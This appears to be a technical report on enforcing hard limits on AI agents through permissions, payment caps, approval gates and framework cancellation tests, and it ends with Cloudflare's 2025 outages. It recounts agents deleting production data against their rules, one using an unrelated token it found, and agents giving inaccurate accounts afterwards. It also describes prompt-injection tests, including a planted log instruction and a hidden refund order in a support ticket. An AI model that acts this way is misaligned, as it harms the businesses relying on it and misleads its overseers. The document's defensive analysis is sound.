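The difference matters most when an agent runs often. Suppose a good model with a clear instruction attempts a forbidden deletion in only 1 of every 10,000 sessions. A company that runs 1,000 sessions a day should expect about one attempt every ten days. A separate program that blocks deletions will stop all of them if every deletion passes through it.

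A system's owner can tell which kind of protection it has by assuming that the model will issue the forbidden command and working out what would happen next. The database in Lemkin's project would carry out the command, but in the current version of Replit, a deletion sent to the read-only replica would fail.

Instructions are still useful, because many things that users want cannot be turned into a rule that a program can check. A program can block the deletion of production data, but it cannot identify every change that a user would want to discuss first. To prevent those changes, the user must either rely on the model's judgement or approve every step.

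### PocketOS and the misplaced token

Separating development from production is not enough if the agent can find a credential that works in both, as a case from April 2026 shows. Jer Crane, whose company PocketOS makes booking software for car rental firms, described it in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. On 24 April, an agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in staging, a test copy of the live system. It hit a credential problem and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, the cloud equivalent of a disk, at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway.

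The agent searched for an API token, a password used by programs, and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage internet domain names, but it also allowed its holder to delete volumes. The agent deleted the volume that held the production database, and the whole operation took nine seconds. Cursor's rules prohibited the agent from running destructive commands unless the user asked for them. Crane concluded, "System prompts are advisory, not enforcing." Crane also pointed out that PocketOS had been using the most capable and expensive model on offer, so the usual advice to buy a better one would not have helped.

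When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. That is plausible, but the model composed this explanation on request, and it is not a record of what caused the deletion. Lemkin's agent was just as definite when it wrongly said that a rollback was impossible.

Railway's account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, differs from Crane's on two points. Crane wrote that all Railway tokens had full powers. According to Abdelwahab, Railway offered tokens limited to one workspace or one project, but its set-up process did not make the choice obvious. Crane also believed that the backups had been deleted with the volume, leaving only a three-month-old copy. Abdelwahab explains that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway keeps separate disaster backups elsewhere. Railway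 recovered the database, as Tom's Hardware also reported.

Crane wrote the post more than 30 hours after the deletion, when Railway still could not say whether recovery was possible. On the Saturday, the rental firms had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and e-mails. A backup limits permanent data loss but does not prevent an outage, and it helps less if nobody knows it exists.

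Railway already had a safeguard that would have helped. A volume deleted through its website remained recoverable for 48 hours, while one deleted through the programming interface disappeared at once. Citigroup's volume limit had a similar gap between two routes to the market. On 1 May, Railway announced in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) that the 48-hour delay now applied to the programming interface too.

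The delay is a hard limit on how quickly a deletion can become permanent. It works only if somebody notices the deletion in time, which is likely for a live database but less so for an archive. An archive that an agent deletes at 6 p.m. on a Friday is gone by 6 p.m. on Sunday, before the office reopens. The delay also wouldn't help if the agent logged in to the database and erased the rows but left the volume in place. So Abdelwahab's statement that the problem can't recur is true only of the command that the agent used.

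### Reading, proposing, changing and deleting

Both agents had permissions that did not depend on what they were trying to do. Podala Narasimha (2026), in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, proposes a more graduated design for agents that manage Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many servers. The design assumes that an attacker may have complete control of the agent, so none of its guarantees depend on the model behaving well. It sorts actions into four kinds and treats each differently in development, staging and production:

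| Kind of action | Development | Staging | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe (read data) | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |
| Propose (suggest a change or do a dry run) | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic, but a person reviews the change before it takes effect |
| Act (make a change) | Automatic | Goes ahead and notifies staff | Needs approval |
| Destroy (delete) | Needs approval | Needs approval | Denied |

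The measure in the second row makes the one in the last row practical. Companies sometimes need to delete things in production, and the agent can still help by proposing the deletion as an edit to the files that describe the system. A person reads the edit and accepts or rejects it, and the files keep a history that makes a change easier to reverse. Replit's publishing step works similarly.

Reading is automatic everywhere, but it can cause harm because an attacker can plant instructions in something the agent reads (prompt injection). In one of Podala Narasimha's examples, a log file contains an instruction for any agent that reads it to free capacity by reducing the number of running copies of a shop's checkout program to zero. Following it would take the checkout offline without deleting anything, so banning deletion would not be enough to prevent this.

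The design checks such a command at two points. A gateway between the agent and its tools first examines each call's arguments as well as the tool's name, because changing the number of copies from four to six is routine but changing it to zero is not. The Kubernetes server then checks the request again and rejects it if the gateway has let it through by mistake. This second check fails closed, meaning that the server refuses the request if it cannot evaluate the rule.

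The sample rule for the server has two limitations that would have mattered to PocketOS. It applies only to requests made under an agent's own identity, so it would not stop an agent that found and used an administrator's token. It also protects only two kinds of running program, not the storage volumes that hold data. Podala Narasimha's design has other defences against both problems. The agent can reach the server only through the gateway, credentials stay with the tools and never reach the agent, and agents get read-only permissions by default. But a company that copied only the sample rule would not have what most people would understand as a ban on deletion.

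The samples also show how easily layers can become inconsistent, a risk that Podala Narasimha acknowledges. The table lets agents make changes in development automatically, but the gateway's sample policy has no rule that allows them to change the number of copies there. The gateway rejects anything that no rule permits, so it would refuse the change. That mismatch is only a nuisance, but in a policy that allowed everything by default, a missing rule would let through actions that should be blocked.

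The paper argues for a design but reports no measurements to show that it works. The design fits both incidents well. Lemkin's agent deleted production data while working in a development session, and Crane's did so while working in staging. An effective block on deletions in production would have prevented both losses.

### Approvals for one exact call, and budgets

When an action needs approval, the gateway suspends it and shows a human reviewer the requester's identity, the agent's reasons, the exact arguments and a preview of the effect. It ties the approval to that one call with a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the tool's name and arguments, so the fingerprint changes if the name or any argument does.

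Suppose the refund agent described earlier asks to pay $45 to customer 1182, and a clerk approves. If the agent then submits $4,500, or $45 to a different customer, the fingerprint no longer matches and the gateway refuses. The approval also expires, so the agent can't use it next week. However, a second request for $45 to customer 1182 has the same fingerprint as the first, so the agent could repeat the refund until the approval expires. To prevent this, the gateway should also mark each approval as used or include a unique request number in the fingerprint.

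All of this assumes that a suspended call stays suspended, which depends on the software running the agent, and that the person reads the request. Citigroup's trader dismissed 711 warnings with one click, and Podala Narasimha accepts that approvals cause fatigue. Letting the agent read and propose actions without asking for approval reduces the number of requests.

Budgets limit actions that are acceptable once but not when repeated many times. Podala Narasimha gives each agent and each session limits on tool calls, changes in a given period, spending, and the amount of text the model processes. In one example, an agent keeps restarting a program that is failing because of a fault in a separate database, and each restart makes the problem worse. A budget of, say, three restarts per program would stop the loop. A circuit breaker can stop it earlier by blocking further changes when one fails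 to improve the signal that prompted it. Podala Narasimha considers such runaway loops the most likely harm in practice because they can happen without an attacker.

A per-session budget is weak by itself if the agent, or a program that calls it, can start new sessions. An agent with a $50 limit per session can spend $1,000 across twenty sessions, so it also needs a limit on its total spending across sessions.

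### How a capped payment credential works

An agent with an ordinary card number can spend up to the card's limit at any shop that accepts the card. A capped payment credential limits how much the agent can spend, where and when. The payments company Stripe offers one called a Shared Payment Token, which was still in preview in mid-2026. Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent* describes how sellers process these credentials. Stripe uses "agent" to mean the application that buys on the customer's behalf, including the ordinary software around any AI model.

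1. The application collects the buyer's payment details, which Stripe stores.
2. The application asks Stripe for a token and specifies the currency, the maximum amount, the expiry time and the seller.
3. The application gives the token to the seller, who never sees the card number.
4. The seller submits a payment with the token. Stripe checks it against the limits and either charges the card or refuses. Lago's *Shared Payment Tokens*, a guide from a company that makes billing software, confirms that the payment fails if the token is invalid, expired or exhausted.
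5. Stripe notifies both sides that the seller has used the token.

The application can revoke the token at any time, which works as a kill switch for that one credential. The example token in Stripe's *The Shared Payment Issued Token object* has a $10 limit and lasts 24 hours. Stripe records how much the seller has taken and deactivates the token when the total reaches the limit.

Stripe enforces these limits outside the model, but the application chooses them. In Stripe's guide, the application sets the maximum to match the purchase total. If an AI model decides to buy a $900 camera and the application automatically requests a token for $900, the token stops the seller from charging $950 but doesn't restrict the model. The token is a hard limit on the agent only if the maximum comes from the user or from a fixed rule that the model can't change. The model must also have no access to the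 secret key that creates tokens, since anyone with the key can create more.

### Signed mandates in Google's protocol

In Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), the user sets the agent's limits. Google announced AP2 in September 2025 and later donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for secure login. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol* describes version 0.2, which relies on mandates, digitally signed statements of what an agent may do. A checkout mandate covers the goods and a payment mandate covers the money.

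Each mandate can be open or closed. An open mandate sets conditions for a purchase that the agent has not yet found, and a closed one authorises a specific purchase. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a user who wants a pair of shoes when the price drops below $100. If the user is not present when that happens, the purchase works as follows:

1. The agent drafts open mandates with the user's conditions. A "trusted surface", meaning a screen controlled by ordinary software and not by an AI model, shows them to the user for approval. The signed mandates name the agent's cryptographic key, so no other agent can use them, and should expire as soon as the task allows.
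2. The agent finds the shoes for $92, and the merchant sends a signed description of the order.
3. The agent signs closed mandates for that order. They contain the order's hash, so the agent can't use them for a different one.
4. The credential provider, which holds the user's payment details, checks the payment mandate against the user's conditions. In some cases the card network does so too. If the check succeeds, the provider releases a credential for the payment.
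5. The merchant checks that the order is the one it signed and that it meets the user's conditions for the goods.
6. The merchant's payment processor checks that the credential is meant for this order, takes the payment and issues a receipt.

Any of these parties may use AI elsewhere in its business, but AP2 requires the checks themselves to run in deterministic code, which always gives the same answer for the same input. The two systems divide the work differently:

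| | Stripe's token | AP2 mandates |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the limits | The application that buys for the user | The user, on the trusted surface |
| Who checks the amount | Stripe | The credential provider and sometimes the card network |
| Who checks the merchant | Stripe | The credential provider and sometimes the card network, if the user has listed allowed merchants |
| Who checks the expiry | Stripe | Each party that verifies a mandate |

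AP2 protects the user only for purchases that go through it. The Universal Commerce Protocol, a related standard for shopping by agents, bars a business from completing an order without a signed checkout mandate, but only where both sides support AP2. An agent that also has the user's ordinary card number could buy from a shop that doesn't support AP2.

### Forty purchases of $99

Suppose a user allows an agent to spend up to $100 per purchase, and a fault makes it buy the same $99 item forty times. Every purchase is within the limit, but the total is $3,960. Like the refund shop, the user needs a cap on total spending as well as on each purchase.

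A single Stripe token would prevent this, because its limit is cumulative. After the first purchase, a $100 token has $1 left, and Stripe refuses the second. But an application that creates a new token for each purchase gets a new $100 limit with it, so all forty purchases go through. The software that requests the tokens therefore has to enforce the cumulative cap. Stripe also allows a token's limit to reset at regular intervals, according to a reference page for Stripe's programming library. A $100 limit that resets weekly permits $5,200 over a year.

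AP2's *Payment Mandate* limits a single payment with an "amount range" condition and total spending with a "budget" condition. The budget goes with another condition that lets the agent use the mandate more than once. With a budget of $500, the agent could buy five of the $99 items for a total of $495, and the sixth purchase would fail. But a user who permits repeated use and sets only an amount range has authorised all forty purchases.

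The budget is harder to enforce than the amount range. The credential provider can check a single payment with only the mandate and the price, but to check the total it also needs a reliable record of every earlier payment under the same mandate. If the mandate allows the agent to pay with cards from two providers, each may see only the payments made with its own cards.

Separate limits for each merchant add up in the same way. The payments company Dakota gives each payee its own budget, so an agent with twelve payees and $500 for each can spend $6,000. Adding a thirteenth would raise the total to $6,500 without anyone changing an existing limit. Dakota therefore requires an overall ceiling before a customer can add a payee.

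### Two requests at the same moment

Like the refund shop's daily cap, a cumulative cap on purchases can fail if requests arrive together. Suppose $80 of the agent's budget remains and it sends two requests for $60, perhaps because two copies of it are working in parallel. A checker that subtracts the money only after a payment is complete will approve both. One that reserves the money first will not:

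| Step | No reservation | With reservation |
|---|---|---|
| First request for $60 | Balance is $80, so approve | Balance is $80, so reserve $60 and approve |
| Second request for $60 | Balance is still $80, so approve | Available balance is $20, so refuse |
| Total spent | $120, which is $40 too much | $60 |

The reservation has to check the balance and subtract the money in one indivisible step. If a program reads the balance and subtracts the $60 a moment later, a second copy can still read a balance of $80 in between.

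The checker also needs a rule for when to release a reservation. If the merchant declines the order, the $60 should become available again. If the merchant's reply never arrives, the payment may still have gone through, so releasing the money could allow an overspend. Holding it could block a legitimate purchase, but for a hard limit it seems better to hold the money until the payment provider confirms what happened.

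AP2 has a rule to stop a shopping agent from approving several orders under one mandate. After presenting an open mandate, the agent must not present another until it receives a receipt showing that the first attempt failed. But the rule relies on the agent to comply, and the agent is the only participant that AP2 expects to run on an AI model. The specification itself treats such an agent as a potential attacker. The rule is therefore only an instruction unless the credential provider also tracks which mandates are in use.

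Stripe records the amount captured on its token, meaning the money the seller has taken. Card payments often begin with an authorisation, which sets the money aside first. Authorisations may not count toward the token's limit, so a developer who relies on that limit should test whether two authorisations of $60 can both succeed on an $80 token.

### The wrong purchase within the cap

In one of AP2's examples, a user asks for two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. Suppose the agent buys two seats at the back of the hall for $940. Because the price is below the cap, the seller is on the approved list and the mandate has not expired, the credential provider and the payment processor have no reason to refuse the payment.

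Podala Narasimha calls such cases "harmful but policy-compliant actions" and lists them among the risks that remain in the Kubernetes design. A more specific mandate would help: if it named the rows or the exact product, the merchant could reject an order that didn't match. A merchant that is unsure what the user wants can also require the user to confirm. Neither helps much with "close to the main stage", which people would interpret differently. The signed mandates and receipts would at least show afterwards what the user had agreed to, which matters in a dispute over who pays.

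Wrong purchases within the cap also add up. Suppose a company's agent makes 500 purchases a month at an average of $80, and 2 percent of them are wrong. The agent wastes $800 a month without exceeding a limit of $100 per purchase, and a monthly budget large enough for the 490 correct purchases would do little to stop the other ten. The company could have someone approve every final order, as AP2 allows when the user is present. That would mean about 17 approvals a day, nearly all for correct orders, and the approver would probably soon stop reading them closely.

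## Whether pausing or cancelling an AI agent really stops it: tests of six frameworks

An approval step protects a company only if the agent does nothing irreversible while it waits, and a stop command works only if it also stops the agent's unfinished actions. Both depend on the agent framework, the software that sends prompts to the model, carries out the model's tool calls and returns the results. Frameworks can often run several steps in parallel, and most let a developer pause a run for approval, cancel it or give it a time limit.

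In July 2026 the developer of SoundGate, a program that controls agents' side effects, tested these functions in six widely used open-source frameworks. They were LangGraph, its JavaScript version LangGraph.js, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, the OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI. The tests compared each framework with four promises that a user might reasonably take its controls to make:

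- Nothing happens while the run waits for approval.
- An action that a person rejects never happens.
- Resuming a paused run does not repeat an action.
- No action takes effect after the run has been cancelled or has timed out.

None of the six frameworks kept all the promises that applied to it.

### How the tests worked

Each of the main tests ran a small workflow in the real framework without an AI model, using a fixed plan and harmless tools that recorded when they acted. It then paused, resumed or cancelled the workflow, or let a deadline pass, and compared the tools' records with what the framework had reported. In the OpenAI framework, where each step is normally a model's reply, a script supplied the replies.

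A model might choose a different plan on each run, which would make a fault hard to reproduce. With a fixed plan, the results were identical in at least three separate computing environments. This repeatability matters because SoundGate's developer had an interest in finding faults that SoundGate could fix. The method shows what the frameworks allow, but doesn't measure how often real agents run into the problem.

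### A rejection that comes too late

Suppose an agent handles a supplier's invoice in two parallel branches. One branch needs a manager's approval to pay $8,000, and the other tells the supplier by e-mail that the money is on its way. The times below are invented, but the order of events matches the tests:

| Time | Payment branch | E-mail branch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Asks for approval and pauses | Starts |
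| 0.1 seconds | Waits | Sends the e-mail |
| 0.2 seconds | The manager sees the request | Has finished |
| 40 seconds | The manager rejects the payment | The supplier already has the e-mail |

The manager's rejection stops the payment but cannot recall the e-mail. The harm would be greater if the second branch shipped goods or closed an account. All five frameworks that offer approval before an action had this fault. CrewAI collects a person's feedback only after a tool has run, so it had no such pause to test.

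In LangGraph this happens because the framework runs a workflow in rounds, and all the steps in a round run together. A request for approval suspends its own branch at once, but the rest of the workflow stops only at the end of the round. SoundGate's developer confirmed this with 1,000 randomly generated workflows, each with one approval step. All 577 side effects in the same round as the approval took place during the pause. None of the 331 parallel side effects scheduled for later rounds did, and neither did any of the 363 that came after the approval on its own branch.

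LangGraph holds the action behind the approval step, but actions running in parallel without their own approval step still run. A faster manager would not help, because the parallel action finishes before the framework returns control to the program that can deliver the manager's answer. In one demonstration, a real web request arrived 512 milliseconds before a scripted rejection.

A developer who foresees the problem can also require approval for the e-mail. *Interrupts*, a guide from LangGraph's maker, LangChain, shows two parallel branches that both pause and explains how to match each answer to the right request. This works only if the developer recognises every action that would be wrong to take without the payment.

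### Actions that repeat when the run resumes

Suppose an agent charges a customer's card $200 and then asks a clerk to approve the delivery, all in a single step. When the clerk approves, LangGraph restarts the step from the beginning, so the agent charges the card another $200. LangGraph.js does the same.

LangChain documents this behaviour, including in its guide to a later release than the one tested. The usual remedy is to put the charge and the approval in separate steps, so that only the approval step restarts. A user on LangChain's forum objected to this in *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume*. The user's team had work that was supposed to run exactly once before a person checked it, and splitting each step in two seemed like an unnecessary formality imposed by the software. The user had found an internal setting that shows whether a step is resuming, but it also switches on when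 the framework retries a failed step, so it could not reliably distinguish the two.

The Microsoft, OpenAI and LlamaIndex frameworks did not repeat the action, because they keep a record of completed work and use it when they resume. Repeating an action after a pause is therefore a design choice.

### Actions that finish after a cancellation or timeout

Whether cancellation stops a tool depends on how the developer wrote it. A Python framework can stop an asynchronous tool when it waits for something, such as a reply from a bank, because the tool gives up control at that point. A blocking tool keeps control until it finishes. Frameworks usually run it on a separate thread (a parallel line of execution), which Python cannot safely interrupt from outside. The framework can then report that it has cancelled the run while the thread goes on to send a payment.

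All five Python frameworks let an action take effect after cancellation, but LangGraph and the Microsoft and OpenAI frameworks stopped asynchronous tools cleanly. LangGraph.js did not, because JavaScript has no way to interrupt an asynchronous operation that has started. Two tools can therefore respond differently to cancellation even if they look the same to the model and to the person stopping the agent.

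| Framework | Parallel action during an approval pause | Repeated action on resume | Action after cancellation | Action after timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Yes | Yes | Yes, with a blocking tool | Yes |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes, with a blocking tool | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes, with a blocking tool | Yes |
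| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes, with a blocking tool | No |
| CrewAI | No prior approval step | Not tested | Yes | Action finishes before the late timeout error |

The timeout results are harder to compare because the frameworks offer different functions. LangGraph and Microsoft's framework offered no time limit for a whole run in the versions tested, so the tests used a deadline in the surrounding program. In both, the action took effect after the program had reported a timeout. CrewAI reported the timeout only once the action was complete, so its report was accurate but the caller waited past the deadline. OpenAI's framework didn't allow a time limit on a blocking tool, which is inconvenient for the developer but avoids offering a limit the framework can't enforce.

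A false timeout is dangerous because the natural response is to try again. If a program reports that a $500 transfer has timed out and the transfer goes through three seconds later, a retry sends another $500.

Other frameworks make the choice of when to stop more explicit. CloudWeGo's *Agent Cancel and TurnLoop Quick Start* describes three ways to cancel: immediately, after the current call to the model, or after all current tool calls have finished. Waiting for tool calls is useful when a half-finished action would be worse than a completed one, for example when a tool debits one account before crediting another. In an emergency, though, this option still lets every current tool call finish.

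The small framework vendor ConnectOnion changed its stop button to end the operating-system process that runs a command and any processes the command started. According to the company's *Stop Is a Process-Tree Operation* (2026), the software first asks the processes to stop and then kills any that remain. The accompanying test starts a real process, sends the stop command and checks that the process no longer exists. This is better evidence of a stop than a "cancelled" message, but killing a local process cannot recall a request that has already reached a bank.

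### How often models make the risky plan

The pause fault matters only if an agent runs an action in parallel with one that needs approval. SoundGate's developer therefore gave several models ten tasks and ran each task 100 times. Each task offered one tool with serious consequences and two harmless lookup tools. A reply counted as risky if it called the consequential tool together with at least one lookup tool.

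GPT-4o produced this plan in 14 percent of the runs in which it called the consequential tool, Llama 3.3 70B in 8 percent, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4 percent and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 2 percent. DeepSeek V4-flash never did. The rates varied widely between tasks. On one clean-up task, the rate was 75 percent for GPT-4o and 90 percent for Llama.

The results also depended on the provider used to reach the model. Llama almost never produced the plan through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, but did so regularly through another provider. Gemini and DeepSeek models also had rates near zero through OpenRouter. In a control test with only harmless tools, the three models still never called two at once, so their low rates through OpenRouter were not evidence of caution. A company could therefore change its exposure to the fault by switching models or providers, even if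 its own code stayed the same.

SoundGate's developer next connected live models to LangGraph, using the three tasks most likely to trigger the fault. An action took effect during the approval pause in 215 of 1,200 runs:

| Model | Runs | Actions during the pause |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 300 | 133 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 300 | 56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 300 | 26 |
| DeepSeek | 300 | 0 |

The test workflow placed the approval request on one branch and the consequential action on a parallel branch. This workflow let the action through every time the model produced the risky plan, so the 215 leaks equal the number of risky plans. In the models' own plans, the calls beside the consequential one were harmless lookups. The result confirms that the fault occurs with live models in a workflow built this way, but it does not mean that 18 percent of payments would go out before a manager approved them.

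The developer ran GPT-4o and Claude on more realistic tasks from the τ-bench benchmark, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. The models often looked up several things at once, but they mostly made changes one at a time. Of the 71 replies that included a consequential action, none also included a harmless lookup. The frameworks still allowed the fault, but the models rarely triggered it on these tasks.

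That protection is weak, because GPT-4o combined two or more consequential actions in 9 of its 52 such replies, though Claude never did. Combining two actions is more worrying than combining an action with a lookup, because the second action can also do harm. In another test, GPT-4o received five tasks that each needed two separate actions, such as deploying software and notifying a team, and it requested both at once in all 500 runs. Such tasks are fairly common in τ-bench, where 45 of the 115 shop tasks and 15 of the 50 airline tasks require at least two changes.

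An attacker can also provoke the risky plan. SoundGate's developer tested this with a support ticket that contained a hidden instruction to issue a refund. GPT-4o followed the instruction and combined the refund with lookups in 95 of 100 runs, compared with 19 for Llama, 7 for Claude and none for Gemini. Newer models may behave differently, so a company would have to repeat such tests whenever it changed models.

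### A gate outside the framework

SoundGate is meant to keep all four promises without any change to the framework. It runs as a separate program, and each tool must ask it for permission immediately before acting. The request identifies the run and the action, for example "run 52, pay invoice 817". SoundGate then applies four rules:

1. If someone has cancelled the run, it refuses the action, even if a leftover thread makes the request later.
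2. If it has already released the same action in the same run, it refuses the repeat.
3. If a person has rejected the action, it refuses every later attempt.
4. If the action needs approval, it holds the action until a person decides.

It releases anything else immediately. In the invoice example, the company would mark both the payment and the e-mail as needing approval. SoundGate would hold the two separately, and the manager could reject both. Lookups never go through the gate, so the agent can keep reading while it waits.

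The rule on cancellation can greatly reduce losses. Suppose an agent has started 40 refunds of $500 on separate threads when a manager cancels the run, and SoundGate has released only two of them. Without SoundGate, the framework might let all 40 go through, at a cost of $20,000. SoundGate would block the other 38, limiting the loss to $1,000.

The rule against repeats depends on the tool giving each action its own name and keeping that name when it retries. If a tool invents a new name each time it tries to pay invoice 817, SoundGate will treat each attempt as a new payment. If the tool uses the name "pay invoice" for every invoice, SoundGate will refuse the second invoice as a repeat. The second mistake is easier to notice, because a legitimate payment fails and somebody complains.

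SoundGate blocked every fault that the tests had found in the six frameworks. In a repeat of the 1,200 live runs, no action took effect during a pause. The developer also ran 20 of τ-bench's shop tasks with SoundGate approving every change automatically. It released all 20 changes the agent requested. The median check took 1.1 milliseconds, a negligible delay in conversations that lasted more than half a minute. Twenty tasks are too few to rule out a small effect on the agent's success rate.

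Preserving SoundGate's decisions through a crash requires waiting for it to save each one to disk, which took about 7 to 11 milliseconds in load tests. That is short compared with the time a person needs to read a request. Tools must fail closed if they cannot reach SoundGate, so an outage stops every action that depends on it.

Computer-checked proofs show that a model of the gate's logic follows the rules whatever order requests and decisions arrive in. The developer also compared the working program with that model over 12 million operations and found no differences. An earlier check had revealed that a tool could get a held action released by resubmitting it without the approval requirement, and that a later approval could then release it a second time. The developer fixed this.

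### When an action bypasses the gate

These guarantees apply only under complete mediation, meaning that every tool call goes through SoundGate. If a developer connects 30 tools and forgets another, the forgotten tool can still act during a pause or after a cancellation. The code that connects a tool is only about 22 lines of Python and is the same in every Python framework. Finding all the tools in a large company's software is likely to take much more work than writing that code.

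Scanning the code for tools that aren't connected to the gate helps, but a scanner can miss calls that the software assembles while running. Some models also try to call tools that don't exist, as Llama did in 117 of 1,000 runs. A framework that passes unknown requests to a general-purpose tool would have to connect that tool to the gate as well.

SoundGate's developer also tested a stronger arrangement where the operating system blocks a tool from contacting anything on the network except the gate. A forgotten tool then fails with an error the first time it tries to send something, so the company discovers the mistake without a loss. An approved payment would presumably need a relay at the gate, because the tool could no longer contact the bank itself. Network restrictions also don't stop a tool from writing to a shared file that another program then acts on. Blocking this requires separate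 restrictions on files and on messages between programs, which the developer tested only on Linux.

Replacing the framework would not remove the need for a gate. In the same tests, Temporal, a system for running long workflows reliably, did not repeat completed actions. But a parallel action still went ahead during an approval pause, and some actions finished after a cancellation or a timeout. Temporal's makers document that cancellation works only if the running task cooperates.

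### Whether the behaviour is by design

Framework makers can fairly reply that much of this is intentional. Parallel branches save time, and pausing them all at every approval would lose part of that benefit. Strands Agents, a framework outside the six, openly lists "All tools running concurrently will execute" among its rules for interrupted tools. SoundGate's developer does not argue that branches should always block one another, and leaves the makers to judge which behaviours are bugs.

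The makers' wording weakens this defence. In a guide to approvals, OpenAI tells developers that "the run pauses until you approve or reject it", which most readers would take to mean that parallel branches pause too. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes the pause more narrowly, saying that the run records a request for approval instead of executing the tool in question. That description allows a parallel tool to act in the meantime, but a manager who sees a paused run may not know which description applies.

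The reply is strongest for LangGraph's repeated steps, because a developer who reads the guide can avoid them. It is much weaker for cancellation, because someone who presses stop in an emergency needs to know whether a transfer is still under way, and a status of "cancelled" is wrong if it is. Frameworks that cannot interrupt a tool could at least report "stopping, one action still running" until the tool finishes.

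Users had already encountered some of these faults. SoundGate's developer collected 13 direct reports from the public issue trackers of LangGraph, LangGraph.js and LlamaIndex. Six involved repeated actions, five involved parallel approvals and two involved cancellation. In one report, a LlamaIndex workflow ran to completion after it had been cancelled or timed out. None of the 13 described an action that took effect while a person was deciding whether to approve a parallel one, so the only evidence for that fault comes from tests. Users might not notice this fault, because the action would look normal.

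LangGraph's maintainers have fixed some of these problems. They merged a fix for single approvals, and in January 2026 closed three bugs that sent answers to the wrong parallel request. They also opened an issue about steps that wait for two approvals but run again after a person answers only one. It was still open in July 2026 as a proposed enhancement. SoundGate's developer reported that a crash at the wrong moment could make LangGraph repeat a completed action on some machines. Several other developers reproduced the problem, and three proposed code changes would fix it.

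### Where a framework lets outsiders intervene

A gate at the tool sees each action only at the last moment. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, identifies seven points at which a control could intervene:

1. when the agent forms a plan
2. when it retrieves information
3. when it selects a tool
4. when it fills in the details of the call
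5. when it commits the action
6. when the tool returns its output
7. when the system records what happened

A control with access to the plan would detect the payment and the e-mail together, and could delay the e-mail. According to Tallam, few frameworks expose that first point, and support for the next three is inconsistent. All of them expose the fifth, because it coincides with the call to the tool. This makes an external gate practical for companies that can't rewrite their frameworks, but the gate has to evaluate each action with little information about what the agent is trying to do. Tallam's design would use all seven points, but so far Tallam has tested only its decision-making core, with simulated agents, so its performance in a real framework is still unknown.

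The fifth point is also the last at which a control can prevent an action rather than try to undo it. SoundGate cannot recall a payment it has released once a bank is processing it. A refund is a reasonable remedy for a wrong charge, but nobody can unsend an e-mail. Tallam therefore proposes that companies decide in advance which actions they can reverse, fully or in part, and require explicit authorisation for the rest.

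When an action has several stages, a company can choose which ones need approval. With a card payment, for example, it can require a manager's approval for the capture but not the authorisation, so the agent can prepare the payment without moving any money. If the manager rejects the capture, the customer's money is still set aside, and a person or another program has to release it.

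## A faulty component and a faulty kill switch: Cloudflare's outages of late 2025

In late 2025, two controls at the internet company Cloudflare disrupted traffic they were not meant to affect, unlike the stop commands in agent frameworks, which did too little. On 18 November a file exceeded a size limit, and the resulting crash stopped most of the company's traffic. On 5 December a kill switch meant to turn off an internal test tool caused errors for more than a quarter of the company's traffic.

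### How Cloudflare scores each visitor

Cloudflare runs servers in hundreds of cities, between websites and their visitors. When someone opens a page, a Cloudflare server filters out attacks, then either returns a stored copy or fetches the page from the website's own server. If Cloudflare fails, visitors see an error page even though the website itself is working. About 19.4 percent of all websites use the company, according to *Cloudflare Outage* (Semjonova, 2025). ThousandEyes (2025), Cisco's network-monitoring service, lists X, OpenAI and Anthropic among those affected by the November outage.

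Each request passes through a program called the core proxy, which applies the website's settings through a set of modules. One of them, Bot Management, uses a machine-learning model to give every request a bot score, an estimate of whether a person or a program sent it. A ticket shop, for example, can use the score to block programs that buy up seats. The model uses a list of features, which are traits of a request that help distinguish people from programs. Every five minutes, Cloudflare rebuilds the file that lists these features and sends it to all its servers, because bot operators change tactics quickly.

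### From a database permission to a crash

Cloudflare's chief executive published an account on the day of the first outage. Prince (2025), in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, traces it through these steps:

1. At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the permissions on a group of databases. They wanted each query to run under its user's own account, so that one user's bad query would not affect others.
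2. The change also let users see a second set of tables that had previously been hidden from them.
3. The query that built the feature file asked for the columns of a table with a certain name, but didn't specify which database. It now found the table in two places and returned duplicate rows.
4. The file grew to more than 200 features. Bot Management normally used about 60 and had a limit of 200, because it reserved memory for them in advance.
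5. The module's check detected the excess and returned an error. The programmers had written no code to handle that error, so the proxy crashed.

Prince writes that the file doubled in size, but doubling 60 features gives only 120. The number of features must have more than tripled to exceed 200, and the post does not explain how.

### A limit with no plan for its breach

The limit of 200 was a generous hard limit, and it kept the module from using more memory than it had reserved. But Cloudflare had no safe response when a file exceeded the limit. The refund shop can carry on as before when its enforcement point refuses a $4,500 refund, whereas a proxy that refuses a feature file still has to decide how to handle the next request.

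Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), the repair plan published on 19 December, identifies two places where better handling could have spared nearly all customers. The module could have fallen back on checked default values when it could not read the file. Failing that, the proxy could have let requests through when the module crashed. Either way, Cloudflare would have been a little worse at recognising bots for a few hours.

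Failing stale, which means keeping the old file whenever a new one breaks the limit, would have been better still, because the last good file was only minutes old when the trouble began. Staff eventually ended the outage by manually restoring an earlier version of the file. Software that failed stale would have done the same thing three hours earlier. It should also alert somebody when it keeps an old file, or the servers could go on using it for weeks.

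Failing open is less attractive for a security check than for most components, because an attacker who could crash the module could use the crash to get past it. A ticket shop in the first minutes of a big sale might prefer an error page to a flood of bots. Cloudflare's later plans let customers choose whether some services fail open or closed.

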